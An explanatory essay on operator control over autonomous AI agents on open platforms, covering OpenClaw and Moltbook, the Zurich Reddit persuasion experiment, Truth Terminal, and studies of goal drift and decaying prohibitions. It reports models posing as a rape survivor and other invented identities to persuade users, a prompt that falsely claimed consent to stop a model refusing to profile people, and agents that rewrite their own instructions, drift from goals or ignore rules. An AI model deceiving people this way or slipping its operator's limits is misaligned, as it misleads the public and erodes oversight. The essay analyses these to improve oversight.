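# How much control people have over AI agents that post and act on open platforms

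## How an agent that posts by itself is directed

An AI agent is a language model that software runs in a loop and connects to tools and accounts, so it can act as well as answer questions. The model reads some text and produces a request, such as to fetch a page or send a message. The software carries out the request and adds the result to the text, and the model continues from there. In the last few years, people have given agents their own accounts on open platforms, which are online services where outsiders can register and act in public, such as social networks, code-hosting sites and blogs. Some of these agents publish without a person approving each message.

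An agent's operator is the person or organisation that sets it up, gives it instructions and can switch it off. Operators usually write a few pages of general text about what the agent is for and how it should behave, and the agent writes the posts itself from that text for days or months. How much control this leaves operators depends on details of the software, so it helps to look closely at one system.

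OpenClaw is a free, open-source program for running a personal agent on the user's own computer. It appeared in November 2025 under the name Clawdbot. Its basic design combines a memory that lasts between sessions, tools such as a file system and web access, and links to messaging services such as WhatsApp and Telegram (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026, *Mind Your HEARTBEAT! Claw Background Execution Inherently Enables Silent Memory Pollution*).

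Moltbook, which opened in late January 2026, is a Reddit-like forum for AI agents, most of which run on OpenClaw or related software. Agents post, comment, vote and form topic communities called submolts, while people can read what they write. To join, an owner sends the agent one line pointing it to a file on Moltbook's site. The agent registers itself and returns a link, and the owner proves ownership with a tweet, as a screenshot on Simon Willison's weblog shows. Wilson, Dang and colleagues (2026) report in *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* that by April 2026 the site claimed over 200,000 verified agents, 2 million posts and 15 million comments, though how much of that activity the agents produced on their own is in dispute. Wilson and colleagues ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week and published the files that directed them, so a single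 cycle can be described in detail.

### One cycle, from the timer to the saved notes

A timer starts each cycle without any prompt from a person. OpenClaw's built-in timer, called the heartbeat, runs every 30 minutes by default, or every hour with some logins to Anthropic's models, according to the documentation page *Heartbeat*. Wilson and colleagues used a separate scheduler set to 20 minutes, which came to about 400 sessions per agent over the week. When the timer fires, the software sends the model a short stock message, which the model processes as it would a message from its user. The default message instructs the agent to read a file called HEARTBEAT.md, follow it strictly, and reply with the code HEARTBEAT_OK if nothing needs attention.

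OpenClaw pastes the agent's instruction files into the prompt before the model produces anything. Bau Lab's *OpenClaw AI Agents* notes that the agent therefore does not choose whether to read the file describing its character.

The agent then visits the forum, following the seven steps in the HEARTBEAT.md file that all thirteen agents shared. It checks its notifications and replies to comments on its own posts. It fetches the 25 newest posts on the site, finds three "that interest you", and comments on them. It upvotes whatever it finds interesting, follows agents it has upvoted several times, and writes a post of its own if it has something to say. Finally, it saves the time of the visit.

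The file doesn't define "interest", so the model picks the thread, rather than a person or a line of code. The model receives the instructions, the notes and 25 posts as input, and generates a selection and a reply.

Moltbook can also require an agent to solve an arithmetic problem, written in garbled text, before its new post becomes visible. The agent has five minutes to return the correct answer to two decimal places. Moltbook suspends the account after ten failures.

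Finally, the agent writes to its files. The software also keeps a transcript of the session and, when the transcript gets too long for the model to process at once, replaces the older parts with a summary. So the next cycle starts with slightly different text from the last one, even if the operator has changed nothing.

OpenClaw's *Heartbeat migration* says that in newer versions the timer is an ordinary scheduled job with its own prompt and notes, and the software no longer reads HEARTBEAT.md when it runs. A new installation still comes with a "Proactive check" every 30 minutes. The cycle is essentially the same, but most of the cases and experiments from early 2026 concern the older setup.

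### Who writes the instructions

The SOUL.md file describes the agent's character. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md personality guide* lists tone, opinions, humour and bluntness as things that belong in the file, and warns against using it as a security policy. The default version opens by telling the model that it is not a chatbot but is "becoming someone", and encourages it to have opinions.

AGENTS.md holds the working rules for what to do at the start of a session, what to write down and what to leave alone. Under OpenClaw's default *AGENTS.md*, the agent may freely take actions such as reading files and searching the web, but should ask before taking others, including sending emails, tweeting and posting publicly. HEARTBEAT.md is the checklist for each time the agent wakes.

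The agent stores its memory in a new log file each day and in MEMORY.md, a shorter file of facts and lessons worth keeping. The default rules restrict MEMORY.md to the main session, where the operator talks to the agent in private. But the heartbeat also runs in the main session by default, so strangers' forum posts enter the same context as the operator's conversations.

SKILL.md comes from the platform. In OpenClaw, a skill is an instruction file that explains how to use a service, and Moltbook's explains how to register, post and vote. It also sets up a routine, which Glama's *Moltbook*, a third-party summary, describes as a check-in every four hours or more in which the agent downloads a fresh copy of Moltbook's heartbeat file, looks at the feed and considers posting. ClawHub's *Moltbook*, a listing in a registry of skills, carries a security warning that because the files are on Moltbook's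 server, a change there can silently alter what the agent does.

An agent's standing instructions therefore come from at least three sources. The operator writes some of the text, OpenClaw's developers supply defaults that many operators presumably never edit, and Moltbook supplies the rest and can revise it. These instructions can conflict. Nine of Wilson and colleagues' thirteen agents had both the default rule about asking before public posts and a checklist that had them comment in every session, and they posted all week. The checklist can be read as the operator's advance permission. Still, the outcome depended on how the model resolved the conflict, and it would have been hard to be sure of that outcome beforehand.

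### Chances, fixed outputs and blocked actions

One expression covers most of what an operator can and cannot do:

P(post | instructions, model, memory, what the agent has just read)

It stands for the probability of a particular post, given the four inputs after the bar. Language models generate text by repeatedly drawing the next word fragment from a set of weighted possibilities, so the same four inputs can produce different posts on different runs. The operator has much more control over some inputs than others. The operator writes most of the instructions and chooses the model from those available. Memory accumulates from earlier cycles, and what the agent has just read was written by other people and their agents.

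A person has exact control when they decide the specific output by writing it, scripting it or approving it before it appears. If a person writes the post, that text has a probability of 1 and every other text has a probability of 0.

General instructions are standing text that sets the agent's goal, character and limits but leaves the specific outputs to the agent. They make some outputs more or less likely, and the effect can be large. One of the thirteen agents was instructed never to ask questions, and it asked practically none. But the operator can learn how large the effect is only by watching the agent's output.

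A permission is a technical limit that holds whether or not the agent follows its instructions. OpenClaw, for example, can limit an agent's activity at night through either an instruction or a technical limit. The default AGENTS.md includes advice to stay quiet between 23:00 and 08:00 unless something is urgent, and the model judges what is urgent. If the operator also sets active hours in the heartbeat settings, the software skips every heartbeat outside those hours, regardless of urgency.

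OpenClaw's *Policy as code* describes how such limits work for tools. The operator can deny a tool, and a denial overrides any rule that allows it. A read-only session hides the tools for editing and writing files from the model. According to the same page, the policy filters tools by name and not by effect, so an agent that may not use the "write" tool but may run shell commands can still change files through the shell. Posting has the same problem. Moltbook accepts posts as ordinary web requests, so an agent without a posting tool can still post if it can send web requests by other means. To rule out an action completely, the operator has to block every way of performing it.

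### Five degrees of control

Suppose an operator wants a forum account to promote a charity that distributes mosquito nets. The operator can set this up in roughly five ways, ordered here from most control to least.

With *scripted output*, the operator writes ten posts and a timer publishes one each morning. The operator knows in advance what each post will say and where and when it will appear. This needs no language model, but the account cannot answer when somebody asks what share of donations goes on salaries.

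Under *approval before posting*, the agent reads the forum, drafts a reply to a thread about malaria, and waits for the operator's decision. The operator could not have predicted the draft, but sees the exact text before it is published. A post appears only if the model drafts it and the operator approves it, so approval can stop a bad post but can't produce a good one that the model never drafts. OpenClaw applies a strict version of this to shell commands. It ties each approval to the exact command and the files involved, refuses to run the command if anything has changed since, and by default refuses when no approval screen is available.

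Approving every post takes a lot of time. An agent that carried out the seven-step checklist in full would write three comments in each of 400 sessions a week, or 1,200 comments. At half a minute each, reading them would take ten hours a week for one agent. This helps explain why operators relax their reviews, and OpenClaw's documentation more or less allows for this. *Standing orders*, its guide to giving agents lasting authority, includes a sample social media programme in which the owner reviews every post for the first 30 days and then gives "standing approval". The review in this sample is also only a line of text in AGENTS.md, so nothing would stop an agent that failed to follow it unless the operator had also set up a block in the software.

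The third degree is *standing instructions with a person watching*. The operator instructs the agent to promote the charity, stay accurate and not pester anyone. Posts go up at once, and the operator reads them afterwards. The operator knows in advance the subject, the rough tone and how often the agent wakes, but not which threads it will enter, or whether it will state a wrong price for a net or bring up donations under a post about somebody's dead relative. The operator can delete a bad post and tighten the instructions, but only after some people have read the post.

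Monitoring the agent also takes effort. Zhang and colleagues point out that OpenClaw's chat window does not show the heartbeat prompt or the tool calls that follow it, and that the operator sees nothing when a cycle ends in HEARTBEAT_OK. The session transcript may contain the full record, but someone has to open it. The guide to standing orders recommends reviewing the logs weekly, which means about 500 cycles between reviews if the agent runs one every 20 minutes.

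*Standing instructions with nobody watching* can use the same files. The charity agent's operator knows as much in advance as before, but is no longer there to catch mistakes. Suppose each session has a 1 in 200 chance of producing a post the operator would have refused. Over 400 sessions, the chance of at least one such post is 1 − 0.995⁴⁰⁰, or about 87%. (This treats the sessions as independent, which is not quite right because each leaves notes for the next.) A watching operator would catch the post within days. If nobody is watching, the wrong price for a net stays up, other agents reply to it, and the charity agent reads those replies in its next cycle.

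The last degree is *instructions the agent may rewrite*. The operator knows only the starting text. If appeals with distressing details get more upvotes, the charity agent may add a note to AGENTS.md to lead with such details, and that note then counts as an instruction in every later cycle. After a month, the file might still describe a campaign for mosquito nets, or it might describe something the operator would not have set up.

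Letting an agent rewrite a file that directs it is close to the default in OpenClaw. OpenClaw's *SOUL.md template* ends with the line "This file is yours to evolve", and the default AGENTS.md has the agent update that same file when it learns a lesson. Under the template, the agent should tell the user about any change to SOUL.md, but that is itself a general instruction. An operator who wants the agent to have less freedom has to restrict it, as Wilson and colleagues did by giving none of their agents write access to SOUL.md. A milder option is to keep the files under version control, which OpenClaw's *Agent workspace* recommends as a backup. Each committed change then stays on record, and an operator who checks the record can undo it.

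An operator can control some of an agent's actions more closely than others. The charity's operator, for example, could script any post that states a figure, approve anything addressed to a named person, and leave upvoting to the agent.

### Goal, style and the power to stop

People who say they control an agent may mean that they direct its goal, direct its style, or can stop it. In practice, a person may have one of these kinds of control without the others.

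The goal is what the agent works towards, in the example more donations for nets. In OpenClaw it belongs in AGENTS.md or in the prompt of a scheduled job. Style is how the posts sound, and it is set in SOUL.md. Wilson and colleagues found that changes to SOUL.md affected the length and manner of posts more than changes to the working rules did. An agent can have the dry wit its operator asked for and still promote the wrong charity, but because style is the easiest part to see, the operator may conclude that the agent is under control. Style instructions can also affect what an agent does. One character in the experiment, a habitual dissenter, had a line in its SOUL.md about seeking out threads where everyone agreed, so a description of its temperament also determined where it went.

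An operator can stop an agent without being able to predict what it will write, but even one who has written detailed instructions can't stop it while asleep. The steps depend on the OpenClaw layout. In the older layout, setting the interval to zero turns the heartbeat off, and leaving HEARTBEAT.md empty makes the software skip the run. If the operator deletes the file instead, the heartbeat still runs without a checklist, and the model decides what to do. In the newer layout, the operator can disable or delete a scheduled job, and a deleted job stays deleted after a restart. The general switch for heartbeats leaves other scheduled jobs running, so if the charity agent has a second job that posts a weekly appeal, the operator has to stop that job separately. None of these steps removes what the agent has already published.

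## Approving each post: the Zurich Reddit experiment and Truth Terminal

Having a person approve each post before it goes out looks like the safest way to run an account that a model writes for. The Zurich Reddit experiment and Truth Terminal, two cases from 2024 and 2025, both put a person between the model and the public, but it is surprisingly hard to establish what that person did in either case.

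### The Zurich experiment

On Reddit's r/ChangeMyView, people post an opinion and invite others to argue against it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards it a "delta". The forum has about 3.8 million members, and its rules ban bots and undisclosed AI-generated text. From November 2024 to March 2025, a research team linked to the University of Zurich had language models write comments there to measure how well models change people's minds. The team didn't tell the users or the moderators until it had finished collecting data.

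The accounts had less freedom than an OpenClaw agent. *Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), a draft the team circulated without author names, describes the fixed sequence of steps they followed. A model screened out new posts that required knowledge of events after 2023. The software then randomly assigned each remaining post to one of three conditions. In the "generic" condition, the models received only the post. In the "personalization" condition, they also received the poster's likely age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had guessed from the person's last 100 posts and comments. In the "community aligned" condition, the team used a model it had trained on comments that had won deltas. The models wrote 16 drafts for each post, another model compared them in a knockout tournament, and a "semi-automated" account posted the winner after a random delay of at least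 ten minutes.

The researchers chose the forum, the prompts and the selection procedure, and the models came up with the arguments. According to the draft's text, a researcher reviewed every comment, but its diagram of the process has no step for human review.

The bots posted 1,783 comments in about four months, according to The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash*. *Reddit slams ‘unethical experiment’ that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers said they had tried to launch 34 accounts. Reddit shadow-banned 21 of them within two weeks, so they could still read the forum but nobody else could see their posts. The other 13 averaged 10 to 15 posts a day, presumably in total, since 1,783 comments over 120 days is about 15 a day.

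The draft reports that between 9% and 18% of the comments won a delta, depending on the condition, against 3% for human commenters. This result is weaker than it looks because the team commented on 1,061 posts but analysed only 478, dropping every post that somebody later deleted. Munger, in *do not worry about ethical implications*, points out that the comments may have done better under the posts that stayed up, which could explain the whole effect. He also notes that the comparison does not control for truth, even though a commenter who can make up a relevant life story has an advantage.

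### What the reviewers checked

The researchers' descriptions of their review don't quite agree. In their message to the moderators, which the CMV Mod Team (2025) published in full in *META*, they said that they wrote none of the comments but "manually reviewed each comment posted" to make sure that none was harmful. After the backlash they went further, and CCStartup quotes them as saying that each comment was "reviewed and ultimately posted by a human researcher".

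But the team's preregistered plan, which Munger quotes, allowed review "before or shortly after" publication. If the team often used this option, some of what it called human oversight was monitoring after the fact, and its veto was in practice a power to delete comments already posted. The draft doesn't report how many comments were posted unread or how many a reviewer rejected.

The plan was to delete a comment if a reviewer found it ethically problematic or if it explicitly mentioned that an AI had written it. The second condition served to keep the experiment secret. The plan did not list falsehood as a reason for deletion.

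Many false comments passed review. The moderators listed an AI posing as a rape victim, one posing as a trauma counsellor who specialised in abuse, one posing as a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, and one describing poor care in a foreign hospital. 404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces some of the comments at length. In February 2025, the account flippitjiBBer claimed in a thread about sexual violence against men that a 22-year-old woman had targeted him when he was 15. Another account claimed to work at a domestic violence shelter. A third won 12 deltas for a comment in which it claimed to have a Hispanic wife.

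The reviewers didn't need to do any research to spot these falsehoods. They knew that a language model had written the comments, and a language model has no wife and has never worked in a shelter. They could have vetoed the comments but chose not to, either because they didn't consider an invented life harmful or because they decided that the study justified it.

It is less clear why the models invented so many life stories. The draft paper does not mention giving any account a biography, so the models may have made them up. The tournament could have made them more common. If a model includes a personal story in one draft out of ten, the chance that at least one of 16 drafts contains one is 1 − 0.9¹⁶, or about 81%. If the judging model tends to pick personal stories, they would usually win despite being rare in the drafts. A researcher who reads only the winners can reject any of them, but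 the tournament has already determined what kind of comment the researcher sees.

The team also removed one possible check by the model itself. 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment* prints the prompt for the model that profiled users. In it, the researchers falsely told the model that the users had given informed consent, and added "do not worry about ethical implications or privacy concerns". Without that assurance, the model might have refused to profile strangers.

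### Did a human reviewer make the accounts human?

When users objected that the forum bans bots, the researchers answered that a person had reviewed and posted each comment. According to Administrata's *Researchers secretly ran a massive unauthorized AI persuasion experiment on Reddit users*, a repost of 404 Media's reporting, they admitted breaking the letter of the rule against AI text but claimed to have honoured its spirit.

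This argument has some merit. An account can't flood a forum overnight if a person must approve every comment, and someone has chosen to publish each one. If the rule exists to keep out unattended spam, review before posting addresses much of the concern.

The moderators called the forum "a decidedly human space" and said that people did not come there to discuss their views with AI. A reader who is moved by a survivor's story wants the survivor to be real, whether or not a researcher checked the story first. One moderator told Retraction Watch that the accounts also broke Reddit's own rule against misleading impersonation (*Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns*, 2025). I think most readers of the forum would side with the moderators, because the review left the deception in place and its second ground for deletion protected that deception.

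### Who answered for it

Outsiders may not learn who is responsible for an agent's posts even when a person approves each one, as the Zurich case shows. The researchers first told the forum's moderators about the study in March 2025, and the moderators told the forum in late April. The moderators knew the lead researcher's name but withheld it at the researchers' request, and the university also declined to give names.

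The university's ethics committee had reviewed the project in April 2024. It called the study "exceptionally challenging" and advised the researchers to justify their approach better, inform participants as much as possible and comply fully with the platform's rules. The advice was not binding. After the moderators complained, the university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but told the moderators that the risks were minimal and that blocking publication would be disproportionate.

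The university later distanced itself further from the study. Swissinfo's *How a fake news study tested ethical research boundaries* reports the university's statement that the lead researcher had left in September 2024 and started the experiment only afterwards, so the researchers were responsible. Zurich's data protection commissioner had not yet opened a formal investigation, and said her office did not know whether the university or individuals had run the study.

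Reddit acted faster. Its chief legal officer, Ben Lee, called the experiment "improper and highly unethical", announced formal legal demands and said the company had banned all the accounts. A spokesperson told Research Live (*Researchers used Reddit to conduct undisclosed AI-based study*) that Reddit had identified most of the accounts before the researchers came forward. This fits the 21 early shadow bans, though Lee also said the company had not known about the experiment. Reddit could evidently flag an account as inauthentic without knowing who ran it or why. The researchers eventually apologised, dropped their plans to publish and stopped using the data.

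### Truth Terminal

Truth Terminal is a chatbot with an account on X. Andy Ayrey, a developer from New Zealand, made it by modifying Llama, an openly available language model from Meta. The chatbot became famous in 2024 for posts about a made-up religion based on "Goatse", an obscene image from the early web. Solana recounts in *Slop World* that the investor Marc Andreessen gave Truth Terminal $50,000. Crypto traders then created a token called GOAT in response to its posts, and the tokens the chatbot received were at one point worth over a million dollars.

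In mid-July 2024, Ayrey said he was filtering Truth Terminal's output. "There's no unsupervised posting yet", he wrote in a post recorded by Know Your Meme. At that stage, the model wrote the posts and he decided which ones the public saw. Many people nevertheless took the story as one of an AI that made its own fortune.

His later descriptions emphasised the model's independence more. IQ.wiki, a crypto encyclopedia and not a strong source, reports that in October 2024 he stressed that the account wrote its tweets autonomously. A year later, the BBC's *An AI became a crypto millionaire. Now it's fighting to become a person* (2025) described his program World Interface, which he says essentially lets the model run its own computer, open applications, browse the web and talk to other AIs. The account often posted dozens of times a day.

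The July 2024 statement is the clearest evidence about approval, and it points to a person in control of publication. The statements that the model writes its own posts and has access to a browser don't settle whether a person checks the posts before they are published. Posting may have moved steadily from supervised to unsupervised, but these statements don't establish that, because they concern different things.

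### How selection can steer an account

An operator can steer an account by choosing which posts to publish, even without writing any of them. Suppose 5% of a model's drafts are about one joke, and the operator approves all of those but only a tenth of the rest. Out of 1,000 drafts, the operator would publish 50 about the joke and 95 others. About a third of the published posts would then be about the joke, and followers may conclude that the model is obsessed with it. Nothing in the public record shows that Ayrey selected posts in this way, but followers who see only the published posts cannot tell whether a recurring topic reflects the model's fixation or the operator's choices.

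An operator can also influence an agent before it writes any posts. The BBC says Ayrey's goading helped produce the "Gnosis of Goatse", the text behind the religion, in one of the AI conversations he had set up. He also modified the model that wrote the posts. The newsletter brainwormsusa says Ayrey and the bot made the memes and the money "working together", which seems right for the period when he was filtering the bot's posts. In *Andy Ayrey on Truth Terminal, Agentic AI, and Data Commons*, Agnew calls Ayrey the bot's "human operator" and describes systems of this kind as "semi-autonomous".

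Whether a person approves each post matters more when money is involved. On 21 October 2024 Ayrey disclosed that he held 1.25 million GOAT tokens. He said that they were gifts, that he had not traded them, and that trading on his inside knowledge would go against his integrity. If a person approves posts that can move the price of something he owns, he shares responsibility for those posts, whoever wrote them. If he has stopped approving posts, he is still responsible for having set up the account, but he did not choose what it posted. A public log of which posts a person had approved would let outsiders distinguish the two situations.

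### The cost of reading everything

Reading the posts took little time in both cases. At 30 seconds a comment, reviewing the whole Zurich experiment took about 15 hours, or seven to eight minutes a day. At the same rate, an account that posts 60 times a day needs half an hour of review daily. Overwork is therefore a poor explanation for what the Zurich reviewers let through.

The time needed to review posts grows in proportion to their number. An operator with 100 agents that each make 11.3 posts a day, a rate taken from Moltbook, has 1,130 posts to read. At 30 seconds each, this takes about 9.4 hours without breaks, which is more than a full working day. At 43,000 posts a day, a volume also taken from Moltbook, it takes about 358 hours, or full eight-hour shifts for 45 people.

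Thirty seconds is also a low estimate. A reviewer can notice an insult in that time, but finding out whether a mosquito net really costs what the post claims takes longer. If each post takes five minutes to check, the operator with 100 agents needs about 94 hours a day.

### Spot checks

The obvious saving is to read a sample. Suppose the operator reads a share f of the posts, chosen at random, and k of the posts are bad. Each bad post escapes the sample with probability 1 − f, so all k escape with probability (1 − f)^k. The chance of catching at least one is therefore:

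1 − (1 − f)^k

With f = 5% and k = 10, the chance is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. The table gives the chance for other values, along with the reading time for an operator of 100 agents.

| Share read | Reading time for 1,130 posts | 1 bad post | 10 bad posts | 50 bad posts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 28 minutes | 5% | 40% | 92% |
| 10% | 57 minutes | 10% | 65% | 99% |
| 25% | 2.4 hours | 25% | 94% | over 99% |

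Spot checks are good at revealing that an agent has a recurring problem but bad at stopping any particular post, because the operator has in effect given up approval for everything outside the sample. With a 5% sample, a single disastrous post has a 95% chance of getting through. If there are ten bad posts, the operator catches half a post on average.

The formula assumes that the operator samples each post independently, but an operator may be tempted to pick a few agents and read everything they wrote. If all ten bad posts come from one agent out of 100, and the operator reads every post by five agents, the chance of finding a bad post is 5% rather than 40%. The operator would do better to sample posts from all the agents, then read everything written by any agent found to have written a bad one.

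The formula also assumes that the reviewer makes no mistakes. If the reviewer recognises only a share d of the bad posts in the sample, the chance becomes 1 − (1 − fd)^k. With d at one half, the 40% falls to about 22%. d probably falls as the hours of reading add up, but we have no measurement of how fast from either case. The Zurich draft could have provided one by reporting how many comments the reviewers refused each month.

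For some errors, d is zero from the start. A reviewer who thinks it is acceptable for the model to pose as a rape survivor will approve the comment, however many comments they have already read that day and whatever share of them they review. More reading time doesn't help with that. The operator would have to write down beforehand what a reviewer must refuse. A rule against claiming an identity or experience that the model does not have would have ruled out most of the personas on the moderators' list.

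## An experiment with thirteen agents on Moltbook

An operator who no longer reads posts before they go out still controls the agent's files and the choice of model. To test how much these matter, Wilson and colleagues at Columbia University ran thirteen OpenClaw agents on Moltbook for a week, with about 400 sessions each, varying the character file, the model, or the operating rules and memory. Their May 2026 paper provides good evidence that a character file changes how an agent writes. They did not measure whether an agent keeps to a goal or a prohibition, but several other groups did in 2025 and 2026.

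### What the researchers changed and counted

One agent, the control, had OpenClaw's default files and ran on Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model. Four agents differed from it only in SOUL.md, the character file. Four kept the default character but had extra rules at the end of AGENTS.md. The last four kept all the default files and ran on other models.

The researchers computed five measures from the agents' posts and comments: average length, question marks per sentence, disagreement phrases per sentence (from "I disagree" to a plain "but"), the share of words that were hedges such as "maybe", and the number of communities each agent posted in. The table leaves out hedging, which was rare everywhere.

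| Agent | What differed from the control | Words per post or comment | Question marks per 100 sentences | Disagreement phrases per 100 sentences | Communities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Control | nothing | 91.93 | 7.81 | 10.84 | 8 |
| Oracle | character | 9.30 | 0.00 | 3.20 | 5 |
| Explainer | character | 261.47 | 6.17 | 10.59 | 9 |
| Contrarian | character | 122.10 | 23.37 | 32.70 | 7 |
| Mirror | character | 84.25 | 4.82 | 7.65 | 4 |
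| Claude Opus 4.7 | model | 215.87 | 2.11 | 16.32 | 5 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | model | 190.85 | 1.59 | 20.21 | 1 |
| GPT 5.4 | model | 95.60 | 0.00 | 15.37 | 1 |
| Qwen 3.6 Plus | model | 144.48 | 2.64 | 13.62 | 6 |
| Maverick | rules | 88.99 | 18.56 | 6.25 | 8 |
| Sentinel | rules | 84.50 | 4.95 | 4.84 | 4 |
| Drifter | rules and memory | 66.24 | 5.05 | 5.75 | 5 |
| Ghost | rules and memory | 93.15 | 5.33 | 6.99 | 11 |

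### From a character file to a week of posts

Much of Oracle's short character file corresponds directly to something the researchers counted. It includes the line "One precise sentence beats a paragraph", and Oracle averaged 9.30 words, about a tenth of the control's length. It also includes "Never ask questions. You make statements", and Oracle's question rate was 0.00%. Oracle is also instructed to express certainty or stay silent, and the researchers found no hedges in its posts.

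The other characters also mostly match their files. The researchers instructed Explainer to explain every idea fully and to structure long replies with headers or numbered steps, and it wrote 28 times as much per post as Oracle. Contrarian used about three times as many disagreement phrases as the control. The researchers also instructed it to sound confident, but it hedged more than any other agent. Hedges made up 0.92% of its words, compared with 0.26% for the control.

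Oracle's instructions also conflicted with each other. Its character file set a pace of one post or comment per long session, while the shared checklist called for three comments in every session. None of the five measures covers how often an agent posted, so they don't show which instruction Oracle followed.

### Changing only the model

With the files held constant, average post length across the four substitute models ranged from 95.60 words for GPT 5.4 to 215.87 for Claude Opus 4.7. An operator who switches models to save money may therefore get an agent that writes in a noticeably different way, even without changing its instructions.

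The GPT 5.4 agent also had a question rate of 0.00%, although nothing in its files discouraged questions. If the researchers had given it Oracle's rule against questions, it would have appeared to follow the rule whether or not the rule had any effect. Oracle's result is more informative because the control used the same model and did ask questions.

Across the five models, including the control's, the number of communities an agent posted in ranged from one to eight. That spread is as wide as the one across operating rules and wider than the one across characters, so the paper's claim that the choice of model had "surprisingly little effect" on how widely an agent posted is harder to accept.

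### Autonomy, memory and Ghost

The four agents with extra rules formed a two-by-two test of autonomy and memory. Maverick and Drifter had "full" autonomy, with rules to post freely, take positions and act without waiting for human input. Sentinel and Ghost had "limited" autonomy, with rules to be cautious and to check before posting whether a contribution was necessary, accurate and safe. Maverick and Sentinel kept their memory files. The researchers wiped Drifter's and Ghost's files each session and added instructions to treat every session as a fresh start.

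The number of communities each agent posted in came out as follows:

| | Memory kept | Memory wiped |
|---|---|---|
| Full autonomy | Maverick: 8 | Drifter: 5 |
| Limited autonomy | Sentinel: 4 | Ghost: 11 |

Surprisingly, Ghost posted in more communities than any other agent, even though its rules discouraged it from joining new ones without careful consideration. The rules also called for short replies, but Ghost's were slightly longer than the control's.

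Wilson and colleagues suggest that an agent without memory doesn't form a habit of posting in particular communities. That would explain why Ghost, whose memory was wiped, posted in seven more communities than Sentinel, which had the same cautious rules. But Drifter's memory was also wiped, and it posted in three fewer communities than Maverick, its counterpart with memory. Memory alone therefore explains the difference in only one of the two pairs.

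These results could have more ordinary explanations. Agents that post more often tend to reach more communities, and the count does not adjust for this. Commenting in a community is also not the same as joining it, so Ghost may not have broken its rule. OpenClaw also kept the same session for each agent across wake-ups. If the researchers wiped the memory files but left that session in place, Drifter and Ghost could still have had earlier visits in their context.

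### Does personality dominate?

The abstract calls personality "the dominant behavioral lever", while the discussion says that no layer of the set-up dominates universally. The data fit the discussion better, because personality had by far the largest effect on length but not on the number of communities.

Even for length, the experiment compares the particular texts the researchers wrote more than it compares kinds of file. In the character files, they told Oracle to write single sentences and Explainer to give full explanations, so a large gap in length was close to guaranteed. The rules files contained nothing as extreme. OpenClaw puts both files into the prompt, so Oracle would probably have been just as terse if the same lines had been in AGENTS.md.

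The wake-up prompts also differed between groups. In each session, the control and the four characters received a prompt to engage "per your SOUL.md personality". The agents with extra rules received one that pointed to AGENTS.md instead, and the agents on other models received one that mentioned neither file. Comparing the characters with the control is therefore fair, but the other eight agents differed from the control in both setup and prompt. For example, all four agents with extra rules used fewer disagreement phrases than the control, even though two of them had instructions to express opinions. The default character file encourages opinions, and only the control's prompt pointed to it, so the prompt may account for some of the difference. A reminder every 20 minutes to follow the character file may also make its effect look stronger than it would be under an ordinary heartbeat.

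The largest weakness is that the researchers ran only one agent per setting. Hundreds of sessions give a good estimate of how that agent behaved, but not of how a second agent with identical files would have behaved. Each session leaves text that affects the next, so an agent that happens to start in one community may stay there all week. Five copies of the control would have shown how much agents with the same set-up differ. Even without them, a 28-fold difference in length is convincing, but a difference between four communities and eleven might be luck.

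The name "limited autonomy" is also misleading about human control. Ghost and Sentinel checked their own drafts and no person approved anything, so they had as much freedom as Maverick to decide what appeared. The researchers sometimes restarted sessions that had hit rate limits or server problems, but this did not steer the agents.

Finally, none of the agents had an aim beyond taking part, so the study can't show whether an agent told to promote mosquito nets would have kept doing so for a week or started arguing about consciousness instead. The researchers also averaged each measure over the whole week, so readers couldn't tell from the published figures if an agent gradually fell out of character.

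### Do agents keep to a goal?

The first study to test this more directly, Arike and colleagues' *Technical Report* (2025), used a simulated stock market. It gave agents a goal and then exposed them to competing objectives. All the agents drifted from their goal to some extent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best, keeping to its goal for up to 100,000 tokens (the word fragments that models process), while GPT-4o mini drifted at every length tested. The agents more often failed to sell shares that conflicted with the goal than bought such shares.

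Newer models do better. Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited Goal Drift*, instructed agents to maximise profit while simulated news and stakeholder messages pushed them towards cutting emissions. They measured drift as

D = 0.5 − 0.5 × (G − A)/T

where G is the money in shares that serve the goal, A is the money in shares that work against it, and T is the total. An agent with 80% of its money in the right shares and 20% in the wrong ones has a drift of 0.2. Over 30 steps, every model except GPT-4o-mini stayed at or very near zero.

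The researchers then let GPT-4o-mini drift for 30 steps and had another model take over with that history in its context. Several models that had resisted the pressure continued the drift. One of them, Gemini 2.5 Flash, ran nine of the thirteen Moltbook agents. It generally moved further from the goal after taking over. Only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini consistently held to the goal.

This matters for an agent that wakes hundreds of times and continues from its own record. Resisting outside pressure may not be enough if the record already contains a mistake, and switching to a better model may not help if the new model receives the old history. But the stock market is a simple setting with two opposing goals, and in a simulated emergency room, the researchers found preliminary evidence that the effect of inherited history depends heavily on the environment.

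### Prohibitions are harder to keep than requirements

An operator's most important instructions are often about what an agent must not do. *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents* (Gamage, 2026) compared prohibitions with requirements in 4,416 trials across twelve models. Each model read eight formatting rules in a policy file and then worked through a software fault for 5 to 25 turns. Mistral Large 3, for example, followed a ban on bullet points in 73% of trials at turn 5 and 33% at turn 16, but included a required incident number every time.

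An operator who checked only for the incident number would have concluded that the agent was following its rules. Repeating the rules during the session restored compliance. However, the tests covered only harmless formatting rules, and the steep decline occurred when the prompt included about 10,000 tokens of extra tool descriptions. One model, Gemma 4 31B, showed almost no decline.

Compliance can also decline as an agent produces more work. McMillan (2026), in *Instruction Adherence in Coding Agent Configuration Files*, varied the size and structure of a coding agent's instruction file and found that these mattered less than how much the agent had already written in the session. Each additional function was associated with about 5.6% lower odds of following a simple instruction. If compliance started at 90%, a steady decline at that rate would bring it to about 83% after ten functions.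 The actual decline was uneven and appeared in only two of the three tasks that involved several functions.

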